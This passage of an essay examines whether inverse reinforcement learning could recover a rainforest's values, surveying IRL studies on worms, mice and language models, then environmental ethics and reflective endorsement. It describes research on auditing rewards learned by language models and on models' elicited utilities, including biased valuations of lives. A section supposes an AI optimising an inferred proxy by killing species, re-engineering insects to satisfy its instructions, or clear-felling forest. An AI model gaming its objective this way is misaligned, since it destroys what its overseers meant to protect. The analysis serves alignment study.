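π(s′ | s) ∝ P(s′ | s) exp( v(s′) )

P is the chance of reaching state s′ by drifting alone, and v is the value of being there. If drifting would take a worm to warmer and cooler ground equally often, and v is 1 higher for the warmer ground, the worm goes to the warmer ground about 73% of the time.

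For fed worms, the value was highest at a steady 20 °C. They favoured getting warmer below 20 °C and cooler above it. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, at any temperature. For starved worms, the value was lower at 20 °C than at the temperatures around it, and they didn't use the rate of temperature change to get away from it.

Three checks supported these results. A model that included both temperature and its rate of change predicted held-out movements better than one with temperature alone. Simulated worms gathered around 20 °C whether they started at 15, 20 or 25 °C. The patterns in the fed worms' values were much stronger than those inferred from 1,000 shuffled versions of the temperature records.

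The best evidence came from the worms' nervous systems. Earlier experiments had shown that a pair of neurons called AFD signals how fast the temperature is changing. In worms without working AFD neurons, the inferred values no longer depended on the rate of change, and the worms moved towards the cold. Removing another type of temperature-sensing neuron, AWC, made little difference. Sennesh and Ramstead hoped for this kind of evidence when they proposed studying mechanisms as well as behaviour.

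Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a separate function to each group of worms. The function for fed worms would have predicted that starved worms also gather at 20 °C, which is the opposite of what they do. A natural explanation is that fed worms go to 20 °C because they have learned to expect food there. Food wasn't one of the model's variables, so the model could only represent a preference for food as a preference for a temperature.

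To use this model on a forest, a researcher would need to know how the forest would change if it were only drifting, without any steering. Momentum gives a rough answer for a worm, but for a forest she would have to decide which parts of growth, death and seed dispersal count as drifting. Whatever she left out would look like steering.

### Mice in the dark

A mouse's motives can change within a minute, which is a problem for IRL methods that assume a fixed reward. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022) let the reward vary over time in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*. They used recordings of mice that spent seven hours moving freely in and out of a dark maze with 127 locations. Ten were thirsty and could drink at the end of one passage. Another ten were not thirsty and had no water in the maze.

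The model builds the mouse's reward from a few "goal maps". Each map u gives a reward for every location *s*, and its weight α changes over time:

r_t(s) = Σ_k α_{k,t} u_k(s)

For the thirsty mice, the program found two reward maps, one with a high reward at the water and the other at the entrance to the maze, which led home. The water was worth more than home at the start of an outing, but this reversed after about six seconds. For the other mice, it found a home map and one that Ashwood and colleagues called "explore", which rewarded many places in the maze, especially one near the entrance, and gave a very low reward to home.

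They fitted the model to 80 per cent of the outings and used it to predict the rest. It did far better than two IRL methods with a fixed reward.

Evidence independent of the fit also supports the water map. The experimenters had made one group of mice thirsty, and the program, given only the mice's movements, assigned the water a high reward for that group and only an average one for the other. The explore map has no such support, because although it shows that the mice left home and visited many places, they might have done so out of curiosity or to look for food or a way out.

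The weights in this model depend on how long the mouse has been in the maze, not on how much it has drunk. If someone blocked the water spout, the model would still predict that the mouse turns for home at the usual time, though a thirsty mouse might well keep searching. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) makes the related criticism that animals' decisions depend on their history as well as their current state, and proposes a model that includes that history.

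Researchers often test such methods on simulated animals first. Ashwood and colleagues wrote rewards for a simulated agent and recovered them accurately from its movements. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also starts with simulations with known rewards, then moves on to mice. These tests show whether a method works on an animal that behaves as the model assumes, but not whether real mice behave that way.

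Inferred rewards can also be checked against brain recordings. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from the movements of mice exploring an arena with no obvious rewards in it, then compared them with recorded levels of dopamine, a brain chemical whose release is related to reward. The correlation was about 0.3, so either quantity accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation in the other. This is a weak match, but it is still some evidence for the method because the rewards were inferred from behaviour alone.

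### Language models with a known reward

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model earns reward for text that people would prefer. A researcher who does this training herself knows the reward exactly, so she can compare it with the reward that IRL infers from the model's behaviour.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters (adjustable numbers). They trained both to produce less toxic text, using a classifier's toxicity score as the reward. They then gave an IRL program pairs of texts, each with a non-toxic example to represent the model's behaviour after training and a toxic one to represent its behaviour before. The program had to find a reward that scored the non-toxic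 text higher.

The reward recovered from the larger model classified 500 new sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 88.5 per cent accuracy, and the one from the smaller model with 84.2 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 per cent.) But the pairs were already sorted by toxicity, which gave the program a strong clue to what the models' training had rewarded. Someone looking for a goal she didn't already suspect couldn't sort the examples this way, and she couldn't compare the Amazon with a version of itself from before it acquired its goal.

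Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting. For the smaller model, eight of these rewards performed about equally well, but some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because users can choose the reward that suits their purpose. That is reasonable for someone who wants a good toxicity filter, but a user's purpose doesn't help determine which of the eight correctly describes what the model learned to pursue.

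The program returned a reward even when the original training had gone badly. In one such case, it gave toxic and non-toxic sentences average scores of about 406 and 407, and classified them no better than chance. This failure could be detected because the sentences already had labels. A forest would have none, so a useless reward could look as precise as a good one.

A more demanding test was to train language models again, this time on the recovered reward:

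| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Trained on the original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Trained on the recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |

The figures are the chance of a toxic response on a standard set of prompts. For the smaller model, the recovered reward worked about as well as the original, which is good evidence that it captured what mattered for this task. For the larger model, the test provides much less evidence, because even the original reward barely reduced toxicity.

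*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) addresses the problem that many rewards can fit the same data by inferring a probability distribution over possible rewards, which narrows as more evidence comes in. The method also identifies prompts so unlike the data that nobody should trust the inferred objective on them. A similar warning about a forest's inferred values would be useful before an AI cut down any of its trees.

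### Language models' choices between outcomes

Researchers can also ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. As in IRL, the aim is to find scores that explain the choices, but this isn't IRL in the strict sense because the models answer questions instead of acting.

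They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², and assumed that the model chooses *x* over *y* with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If *x* has an average utility of 1 and *y* of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

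The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of preferences were circular (A over B, B over C and C over A). Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have developed value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of these values were alarming. GPT-4o's answers, for example, implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

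One reader reran part of the study with the released code and found that these preferences depended heavily on the wording. When the question stated what would be lost with each choice, GPT-4o's preferences among nations and religions became much weaker. The research team replied that the two options were never meant to be mutually exclusive, so a question that made them exclusive described different outcomes and could reasonably produce different utilities. That may be right, but an AI that has to decide whom to rescue must choose between mutually exclusive options, and utilities that don't hold for such choices can't be used to predict what it would do.

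Critics also pointed out that some models tend to pick whichever option comes first. The study asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. The study argued that some models express indifference this way. It could equally be a habit that hides a preference, and the combined answers can't distinguish the two explanations.

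Earlier studies had similar trouble when they gave language models questionnaires written for people. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the results changed with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the permitted form of the answer, so researchers asked models to choose between pairs of options instead. This doesn't seem to have solved the problem, since the paper's subtitle says that deployment context "reshapes" a model's preferences and values.

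High accuracy on held-out choices doesn't settle the matter either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on four topics, including countries and animals. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and topic. The researchers then used the same rankings to test how the models behave, and reported a "utility-behavior gap". In the earlier study, the utilities already predicted answers to open questions less well. Asked which painting to save from a fire, for example, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little over 60 per cent of the time. That is well above chance if there are many paintings, but far below the accuracy on pairs.

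### Redescribing behaviour and predicting it

In nearly all these studies, researchers tested their results on held-out data, and most of the results did well. But held-out data usually come from the same conditions as the rest. A list of the turns that mice usually take would also predict further outings in the same maze fairly well, but like the monkey's memorised route between two trees, it would be no help once conditions changed. By contrast, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, expect a goal-directed system to adapt to new circumstances.

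Suppose someone swaps the effects of each atom's two actions in the magnet, so that "flip" leaves its spin alone and "keep" reverses it. An agent rewarded for agreeing with its neighbours would swap its choices once it had learned about the change, and the magnet would settle as before. But the atoms follow a fixed rule, so atoms in the minority would still choose "flip" and stay there, while atoms in the majority would still choose "keep" and leave it. Although the inferred reward fits the original recording very well, the predictions based on it would be completely wrong after the swap.

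A real mouse would probably do better than the atoms. If someone closed a passage on the way to the water, the water map would predict that the mouse finds another route, which a list of turns would not. If someone moved the water, the map would need to be fitted again, because it attaches the reward to a location and would predict that the mouse goes to the old spot. A reward for drinking would still apply. Whether a reward holds after a change therefore depends on the variables a researcher writes it in. A reward for 20 °C likewise fails once the worms have starved at that temperature.

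A researcher also has to choose the reward function before she sees the new behaviour, and then keep it unchanged. Yamaguchi and colleagues could have fitted their function to fed worms on two of the plates and predicted how fed worms would behave on the third. Fitting a separate function to each group showed how the groups differed, which was useful to biologists, but a researcher who can refit after every change will never find that her reward function was wrong.

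None of these studies applied IRL to an ecosystem or a plant community. A researcher could try it on the Amazon by fitting a reward to records from before the severe drought of 2005, using it to predict which trees would die and what would replace them, and comparing those predictions with the ones from an ecologists' gap model, which includes no goal. If the gap model predicted as well, the inferred reward would have added nothing. If the reward predicted better, that would be some evidence that it holds beyond the years it was fitted to, but not that it would still hold once an AI started felling trees.

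## Whether a rainforest's goals would matter morally

Suppose a reward inferred from old records of the Amazon predicted the forest's recovery better than any gap model, and that the reward was for a closed canopy. Many people would conclude that a closed canopy is good for the forest and that we should help it close. That conclusion needs an argument with several steps:

1. The forest tends towards a closed canopy.
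2. A closed canopy is therefore a goal of the forest.
3. Reaching this goal is therefore good for the forest.
4. We therefore have a reason to promote it.

Philosophers call something *morally considerable* if its interests count in their own right when people decide what to do. The argument is meant to show that a forest is morally considerable.

### Goals and by-products

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, as Dunnington notes in a review of John Basl's 2019 book *The Death of the Ethic of Life*.

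In 1988 the philosopher Harley Cahen argued that an ecosystem's tendency to recover after a fire does not establish that it has a goal, because the recovery may be an incidental effect of what its parts do. He thought that goals could give a system interests but such effects could not. Other philosophers had argued that plants are morally considerable because they pursue their biological goals tenaciously, and the same argument seemed to apply to ecosystems that recover.

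Commuters who cut across a park to get to the station wear a path in the grass. If a gardener reseeds it, the path is back within weeks. An inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) program could easily infer a reward for bare ground along that line, even though neither the individual commuters nor the crowd as a whole wants bare ground.

Cahen thought that a forest's stability is a by-product of what its individual organisms do. The canopy closes, for example, because each seedling grows towards the light. He allowed that an ecosystem could have goals of its own if natural selection had favoured some whole communities over others. But mainstream ecology and evolutionary theory explained communities by selection on individuals, so he concluded that ecosystems only appear to have goals.

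His argument therefore depends on biology, and new findings could overturn it. The breeding experiments described earlier show that selection between communities is possible when someone arranges it, but nobody has shown that such selection shaped the Amazon.

### A good without feelings

Having a genuine goal might not make anything good for a system. Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that it does, at least for organisms. He called each organism a "teleological center of life", whose activities all tend towards keeping it alive and letting it reproduce. Sunlight is good for a tree and acid rain is bad for it, whatever anyone thinks about the tree. Sunlight can be in the tree's interest even though the tree takes no interest in it, just as a vaccination can be in the interest of a baby who only wants to get away from the needle.

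Taylor would have said that even a malaria parasite has a good of its own, although he thought people could kill dangerous organisms to protect themselves.

*Individualist Biocentrism vs. Holism Revisited* (McShane, 2014) sets out an evolutionary argument, popularised by Kenneth Goodpaster, for this position. Pleasure and pain evolved because they steer animals towards what keeps them alive and away from what doesn't. An amoeba does the same using chemical signals. Goodpaster argued that if feelings are just one tool for reaching biological goals, then what matters is reaching those goals rather than having feelings.

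But pain may matter for a different reason than the one it evolved for. Some people who have lost a leg feel pain where the leg used to be, and this pain is bad for them even though it can't protect the leg. The baby's need for vaccination is also less like the tree's need for sunlight than it seems, because a baby who caught measles would feel it.

Taylor's view needs an account of an organism's goals that doesn't depend on what people want from it. Most recent defenders of the view use the *selected-effect* account of function, which goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright. On this account, a present effect of a trait is one of its functions if the trait exists because it had that effect in the past. Leaf pores let trees take in carbon dioxide, and they exist because they did the same for the trees' ancestors. Letting in carbon dioxide is therefore one of their functions, and whatever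 helps them do it is good for the tree.

On this account, trees have a good of their own but the forest does not, because it has no ancestors from which to inherit traits that selection favoured. McShane thinks the argument fails for two reasons.

Biologists now split up the question of what natural selection acts on. They distinguish replicators, which make copies of themselves, from interactors, which deal directly with the environment, and from evolvers, which end up with the adaptations. If only replicators have interests, then genes have them and trees don't. If interactors have them, then trees qualify, but so do groups and perhaps ecosystems. If evolvers have them, either genes or species qualify. None of these choices includes all organisms and excludes everything larger. A defender of Taylor could use a different test, such as Okasha's unity of purpose, which trees pass and forests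 don't, but then natural selection alone would no longer determine what has interests.

McShane's other reason is that the account bases what is good for an organism on what selection favoured in the past. Suppose a tree flowers at the first heavy rain because its pollinators used to appear then, and in a warmer climate they appear a month later. Selection favoured flowering at the first rain, but doing so now leaves the tree without seeds, so it would be strange to call it good for the tree. McShane expects such mismatches to become common as the climate changes faster than organisms can adapt.

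The drying of the Amazon makes the question of what is good for a forest more pressing. People who restore damaged land have usually tried to bring back what grew there before. If the old mix of species can no longer survive in a drier Amazon, they have to decide whether drought-tolerant newcomers would help the forest or harm it. A reward function inferred from the forest's past might simply assign the old mix a higher value.

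McShane doesn't claim to have shown that ecosystems have interests, only that this argument doesn't rule them out.

### Thermostats and corkscrews

John Basl and Ronald Sandler raised a different problem in 2013. The reasoning that gives a tree a good of its own also gives one to a thermostat, because its makers choose its temperature-sensitive switch for what the switch does.

Giving moral weight to a tree's goals but not a thermostat's requires a relevant difference between the two. Trees are alive, but that answer assumes what is in dispute unless someone explains why being alive matters. Reacting to changes and self-repair don't set trees apart, because computers also react to changes and repair some of their own faults. People make thermostats for their own use, but they have bred blueberry bushes for the same reason, and alkaline soil is still bad for the bushes. A thermostat's goals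 come from someone else's intentions, but a child's parents could also arrange for her to want to be a musician, and the ambition would still be her own.

Basl and Sandler accept that artefacts have a good of their own. They suggest that rusting would still be bad for cars if humans died out. They add that this doesn't settle whether anyone has to take a car's good into account.

In his 2019 book, Basl turned this into a dilemma for *biocentrism*, the view that all living things are morally considerable. As Dunnington describes it, biocentrists can deny that a weed has any welfare, but then they have no reason to give weeds moral consideration. Or they can ground its welfare in selection, but then they have to give corkscrews moral consideration too. Basl concludes that weeds and corkscrews both have a welfare but neither is morally considerable. If he is right, the last step of the argument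 fails even for a tree. Dunnington suggests that biocentrists could base moral standing on something other than welfare or, if they believe in God, on God's purposes in creating living things.

Suppose an engineer plants trees beside a river and chooses each species to keep soil out of the water. Her plantation, like other artefacts, has a good of its own because someone selected its parts for their effects, but the wild Amazon across the river has none. Hardly anyone would think we owed something to the plantation and nothing to the Amazon, which suggests that Basl is right to separate this kind of good from moral standing.

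### Functions without ancestors

Ecologists often say that a species has a function in an ecosystem. Agoutis, which are large rodents, gnaw open the hard fruits of the Brazil nut tree and bury seeds to eat later. Some of the seeds they leave uneaten grow into new trees. An ecologist might say that the agoutis' function is to spread the trees.

*Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* (2025) names four general theories of what such statements mean. Applied to the agoutis, they give different conditions:

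| Theory | Burying seeds has the function of spreading the trees if |
|---|---|
| Selected effects | agoutis bury seeds because doing so spread trees in the past |
| Systemic capacity | it contributes to something the forest can do, such as regrow |
| Organisational | it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains it |
| Persistence-enhancing | it makes the forest more likely to persist |

The agoutis probably fail the first condition, because selection would have favoured burying seeds as a way to store food. In *Functions and Ecology*, Dussault and Bouchard argue that selected-effect theories fit ecology badly even when philosophers relax them.

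*A persistence enhancing propensity account of ecological function to explain ecosystem evolution* (2017) argues for the persistence theory, in which a trait's function depends on how it tends to help the ecosystem persist, whatever the trait's history. The theory still connects function to evolution, because ecosystems can evolve by outlasting one another even if they never reproduce.

In an invented example, 50 of 100 forest patches hold water especially well. A drought destroys 10 per cent of these and 40 per cent of the others, leaving 45 and 30, so the share that hold water well rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A second drought like the first raises it to 69 per cent, although no patch has had any offspring. If this counts as selection between communities, Cahen's exception might apply to real forests after all.

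Jay Odenbaugh objects to the persistence theory and the organisational theory on practical grounds. He writes in *Ecological Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* that ecologists rarely provide evidence that an ecosystem has a propensity to persist, or that its parts maintain one another as the organisational theory requires. He defends the systemic capacity theory, which has weaker requirements, and in *Functions in Ecosystem Ecology* (2019) he applies it to experiments on how biodiversity affects ecosystems.

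Odenbaugh's theory accurately describes what ecologists do, but it can't support the claim that anything is good for a forest. Under the theory, mosquitoes have a function relative to the Amazon's capacity to spread malaria, just as agoutis have one relative to its capacity to regrow. Nothing in the theory makes one capacity more worth having than the other.

The persistence theory seems more promising because it picks out one result, the survival of the system. But a hill of hard rock outlasts a hill of soft rock, and nobody thinks hardness is therefore good for the hill. A defender could limit the theory to systems of living things that keep each other going. Even then, when people burn forest for pasture, the grasses that replace it can fuel more fires, which kill young trees and leave room for more grass. Because this cycle keeps the pasture going, fire would be good for the pasture and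 bad for the forest it replaced. We would need a further reason to favour the forest over the pasture.

### Valuing the community directly

Some philosophers value ecosystems without first showing that they have goals. The American conservationist Aldo Leopold proposed a "land ethic" that "simply enlarges the boundaries of the community" to include soils, waters, plants and animals (quoted in Sagoff, *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*). He judged an action by whether it tended to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of that community.

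J. Baird Callicott developed the land ethic in a 1980 essay. According to a passage that Jamieson (1997) quotes, this ethic places ultimate value in the living community and values its members by how they affect the community's good. A bee that pollinates a rare tree could then count for more than a deer that eats the tree's seedlings, although the deer probably feels more.

Holmes Rolston responded to the objection that an organism's parts work together, whereas the organisms in an ecosystem struggle against one another. Young pines, for example, smother one another, and black walnuts poison the plants around them. Rolston thought it was a mistake to judge an ecosystem as though it were a badly organised organism. He saw it as a more loosely organised kind of system, and valued it for producing organisms and species.

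This avoids Cahen's objection but leaves open why anyone should share the valuation. *How ecological collectives are morally considerable* answers with a theory of moral feelings that runs from David Hume through Charles Darwin to Leopold. Roughly, people evolved to care about the groups they belong to, and once they understand ecology they can come to see the land as one of those groups. This may well explain why many people care about the Amazon, but it is less clear what reason it gives a logger who doesn't care about it to start doing so.

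Newman, in *Intrinsic value as a topic of argument, not a premise of policy*, distinguishes two senses in which a forest could have intrinsic value. In the weak sense, it has intrinsic value if people value it for its own sake. Newman compares this to a coffee cup that someone treasures because it was her mother's. Anyone who breaks it on purpose wrongs her, not the cup. In the strong sense, destroying a forest would wrong the forest, whether or not anyone cared about it. Newman accepts the weak claim and argues that nobody has adequately defended the strong one, because ecosystems have no consciousness, interests or unified welfare.

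The facts about ecosystems are also in dispute. A critic on OpenMind says Callicott, Leopold, Rolston and Taylor all rely on some version of a balance of nature. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* reports that ecologists increasingly treat change as normal. It also reports that groups of species don't come and go as units, much as Gleason had argued. If a forest has little stability to preserve, a follower of Leopold has to decide which changes count as damage.

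### Two thousand eggs

On the *sentientist* view, only beings with experiences have interests. Wayne Sumner defended the idea behind this view in 1996 by distinguishing welfare from being a good specimen of a kind. A tall mahogany with a straight trunk is an excellent specimen. Welfare is how well a life is going for the one living it, and Sumner thought this depended on that individual's own attitudes towards its life, which a mahogany doesn't have. Some defenders of plants would reply that a tree can still be healthy or sick and that its health deserves consideration, but sentientists don't see why it should if the tree can't feel anything.

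For a sentientist, a closed canopy matters only through its effects on sentient beings such as monkeys, frogs and people, and those effects could be bad. A frog might lay 2,000 eggs in her lifetime. If the population stays the same size, on average two survive to breed, replacing her and her mate. The other 1,998 die before breeding, many of them eaten or starved. A forest that recovers after a fire has room for more frogs, which means many more early deaths.

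Whether that makes the recovery bad for frogs depends on facts that nobody knows. Suppose each of the two survivors has a life worth 100 and each early death counts as −1. The total is 200 − 1,998, or −1,798. But if 1,800 of the young die before they can feel anything, only 198 deaths count, and the total for the same forest is +2. These numbers are also invented.

Sagoff argued that animal liberation and environmentalism are incompatible because wild animals suffer from hunger, cold, disease and predators. If we must relieve animals' suffering wherever we can, we must help wild animals as well as farm animals, but a forest managed to reduce all this suffering would hardly be wild. Sagoff sided with the environmentalists, but a sentientist can accept the same reasoning and conclude that wildness is worth less than people think.

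One reply to the gloomy picture of the frogs is that a short life may contain enjoyment as well as a bad death. A tadpole might feed contentedly for days before a fish swallows it in a second. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng used a model of how feelings evolve to argue that suffering probably outweighs enjoyment in nature. In 2019 Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the model, and the corrected version doesn't show which is greater. In the corrected version, a higher rate of failure to reproduce can make average welfare either better or worse, so the number of early deaths alone doesn't show whether suffering outweighs enjoyment.

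Another reply is that people who tried to help would probably make things worse. Removing the fish that eat tadpoles might leave more tadpoles to starve. This is a good reason to leave the frogs alone for now, but it doesn't make their deaths less bad. Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argued in *Zoopolis* (2011) that we should treat wild animals like sovereign nations, which outsiders shouldn't run even for the inhabitants' benefit. Their argument suits monkeys, which manage their own lives fairly competently, better than tadpoles, nearly all of which die before they become frogs.

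A follower of Callicott could reject the frogs' feelings as the standard and say that predation is part of a healthy community. This position is consistent, but it won't persuade anyone who started out caring about the frogs.

### One function, many or none

These views call for different things from anyone who wants to know what a rainforest's values are:

| View | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Persistence gives ecosystems goals, and goals matter | One function for the whole forest |
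| Only organisms have goals, and their goals matter | One function for every organism, including trees and fungi |
| The land ethic | A measure of the community's condition, whatever the forest tends towards |
| Sentientism | One function for every animal that can feel |
| Only people matter | None for the forest |

Only the first view makes Flint's question about the forest's value function directly relevant to what we owe the forest. A follower of Leopold might use the same function as evidence of what keeps the forest stable, but she wouldn't have to adopt it, because her standard doesn't come from the forest's behaviour. If the Amazon began to turn itself into dry grassland, she could still consider that a loss.

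A sentientist couldn't read value functions directly from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer what each animal pursues, but she wants to know how each animal's life feels to it. A frog behaves as if laying eggs were extremely valuable, but this is little evidence of how it feels to be one of its tadpoles.

One can also care about both animals and ecosystems. Sebo concludes in *Are individuals or ecological wholes what matter?* that both individuals and wholes do. Anyone who agrees has to combine the functions, and Newman uses a rainforest to show how hard this can be. A government makes the forest a strict reserve for the forest's own sake. An Indigenous community has lived there for generations, clearing small plots, hunting, and gathering plants for medicine and ceremonies. The management plan bans further clearing and restricts hunting. If the forest and the community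 both matter for their own sake, we still need a way to decide which should take priority.

Newman counts this against basing policy on the forest's value. Doctors face a similar difficulty when two patients need the same ventilator, and a doctor who can't find a rule for choosing between them doesn't conclude that one of them has no value. But doctors know what each patient stands to lose. In the reserve, people would have to compare the loss of a family's garden with whatever the forest loses when someone clears a plot, and they don't agree that the forest loses anything.

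## Whether people would endorse the outcome on reflection

A builder who can't settle what people owe a rainforest might still give an AI the forest's inferred value function to pursue. Flint asked whether people would look back on the result and be glad. Nobody has tried it, so the outcomes below are this report's own inferences from the models in earlier sections, and the numbers are its own calculations.

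### What the AI would do

The beetles and caterpillars that shared vines and shrubs settled at a disturbance, *d*, of 1.95, the smallest value that would stop both insects from increasing. An AI trying to minimise *d* could lower it further by removing species. Killing the caterpillars would reduce *d* to 1.75, and killing the beetles too would reduce it to zero. In the Amazon, the AI would also remove the leafcutter ants, tapirs and monkeys. Only the animals' needs had kept *d* above zero, so once the animals are gone, no needs remain to limit what the AI does.

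The builder could try instructing the AI to keep *d* as low as possible while ensuring that any beetle or caterpillar that turns up cannot multiply. The AI might then change the insects. In untouched vegetation a beetle would find about 3.26 units of food and a caterpillar 3.63, and each needs 1. If the AI bred beetles that needed 3.3 units and caterpillars that needed 3.7, both would starve even in untouched vegetation, so the AI could set *d* to zero and still obey its instructions.

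An AI that minimised MacArthur's function Q would kill the plants as well as the animals if it could, whereas one that minimised *d* would kill only the animals. Q falls when less plant food goes uneaten or when the insects need less to stay alive. An AI that could change only the number of insects would leave them alone, because the community is already at the minimum. But an AI that could cover the forest in concrete would reduce Q to zero, because there would be no plant food left uneaten and no insects to feed.

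An AI that maximised the weight of living things would do damage that is less obvious. It might first remove the lianas, which weigh little and slow the growth of the trees they climb, and then the animals that eat seedlings. It could then replace slow-growing species with whichever tree holds the most wood per hectare. If it maximised growth instead, it would also fell the trees repeatedly. Suppose a plot adds 20 tonnes of wood a year for ten years and 5 tonnes a year after that. Over fifty years, it averages 8 tonnes a year if left alone, and 20 if the AI clears and replants it every ten years.

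These functions could all fit a real forest's record well. Some invented figures show why that is so little comfort:

| | Living matter (tonnes per hectare) | Tree species |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt clearing | 10 | 5 |
| Young forest | 120 | 80 |
| Old forest | 300 | 250 |
| The AI's plantation | 450 | 1 |

A forest recovering by itself passes through only the first three rows, where more living matter always comes with more species. A researcher watching it couldn't tell whether it was "after" weight or variety, because either guess would predict the next recovery equally well. The two guesses give different results in the last row, which the forest could not reach because it has no fertiliser and can only grow from the seeds that arrive. The AI with a chainsaw could also produce states that the forest could not reach by itself. Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after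 Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control.

Flint mentions a gentler kind of AI, a *satisficer*, which stops when a result is good enough. If the target is 250 tonnes per hectare, the old forest already meets it, so a satisficer does not need to change it. But on the burnt clearing, natural regrowth and a plantation would both reach the target eventually, and the plantation would probably reach it sooner.

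### Toes, rabbits and people

A better function might avoid all this. Flint's argument is that the builder may be looking for it in the wrong place.

In Flint's thought experiment, the builder first proposes to study one person's toe for aeons, using simulations and any other future technique. Flint expects everyone to object that the toe doesn't contain what the builder needs. The builder next proposes to study a rabbit, and might work out what it would do if it had longer to think, evolve its descendants in a simulation, or give it a powerful computer. Because the aim is to benefit the whole forest, the rabbit would have to contain the answer to how much rabbits matter compared with trees, and even to whether "welfare" is the right thing to ask about. Flint doubts that it does, and asks why a human brain should be different.

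He then works backwards from the adult brain to a child's brain, an embryo, a strand of human DNA, and finally the DNA of the first organism to have any. If a method can extract the answer from an adult brain, it should also work on whatever the brain grew from, as long as the builder can simulate the growth. Anyone who finds that absurd has to say at which stage the information first appears.

It makes sense to examine the woman's adult brain rather than the embryo she grew from, because her brain contains things the embryo lacked. She can judge a land dispute only because other people taught her to speak and showed her how disputes go. But this also supports Flint's argument, because if she spent thirty years acquiring that information from the world, there is no reason to think she had finished on the day the AI scanned her brain. Flint believes his own intentions have developed in this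 way, and he wouldn't trust a scheme that looked for his deepest ones in his body today. He calls this an introspective conjecture. He is more confident that a builder who looks for the answer in one part of the world should be able to explain how it got there.

A rainforest contains a great deal of information that no brain does, and an AI looking after it would need to know much of this, such as how dry the soil can get before the trees die. The forest is less likely to show whether the trees' needs should come before a family's garden. *Hot Air Doesn’t Disagree* illustrates this with a rabbit eating grass. The rabbit doesn't think that it *should* eat grass. Someone could invent an argument that it should, but nothing in the rabbit processes such arguments, so its behaviour is no evidence that it accepts one. Likewise, when trees close a gap in the canopy, that is no evidence that they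 accept an argument for closing it.

One reader thought that a toe might contain too much information, and he had a point, since its cells carry a complete human genome. He compared the task to discovering general relativity from a few frames of a falling apple. But an AI that can infer that much also has to decide which of its possible inferences matter, and the toe contains no rule for deciding this.

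Another reader defended examining people. He argued that even a snapshot of one person's values would rule out many disasters, such as an AI that turns everything into paperclips, though it wouldn't rule out the bad things people do. He also thought that a person contains the process by which her values improve, so an AI that captured this process could follow it to better versions of her. This is a good answer to the objection that her present opinions are out of date, but where the process leads depends on what she experiences. If an AI simulated a young woman from Manaus working for ten years at a logging company and, from the same starting point, for ten years as a botanist, she could easily end up with two different views of the forest. Nothing in her mind today determines which ten years the AI should simulate.

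People may also have fewer long-term intentions than either side supposes. In a LessWrong discussion of a post called *intent alignment seems incoherent*, one contributor agrees, for this reason, that it makes little sense to align an AI with such intentions. He would have the AI follow instructions in the short term, as the person giving them meant them. An AI told to put out a forest fire could do so without any theory of value. What happened to the forest over a century would then depend on who gave the instructions.

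### Gladness that survives the facts

People can approve of an outcome in retrospect because they don't know what was lost. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of his colleagues treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, so nobody noticed the full decline. Children who grow up beside the AI's plantation and never hear a howler monkey may likewise be happy with it. Their approval would count as endorsement on reflection only if they still approved after learning what used to live there.

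Philosophers usually describe this kind of reflection as a search for *reflective equilibrium*, an idea from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person compares her general principles with her judgments about particular cases, and revises whichever seems less secure until they fit together. Suppose a woman thinks that a damaged forest should be restored to how it was before people arrived, and also that a family should keep the Brazil nut trees their ancestors planted. When she learns how many of the Amazon's useful trees people planted or protected, she sees that her principle would count against keeping the family's trees. She might change it to "before industrial logging" and test it on another case. She endorses a plan on reflection if she would still approve of it after completing this process and learning the relevant facts, though someone else could complete the process with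 different principles and judgments.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed having an AI work out where such reflection would lead. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is box A, but his *volition* is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. If he gets box A, one sign that something has gone wrong is that he will later wish he had chosen box B. This is very close to Flint's test.

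Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to everyone. It is what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were better people by our own standards and had matured together for longer. It includes only the wishes that would then agree. The AI calculates this from people as they are now, so it can't raise a generation that likes plantations and use that generation's preferences instead.

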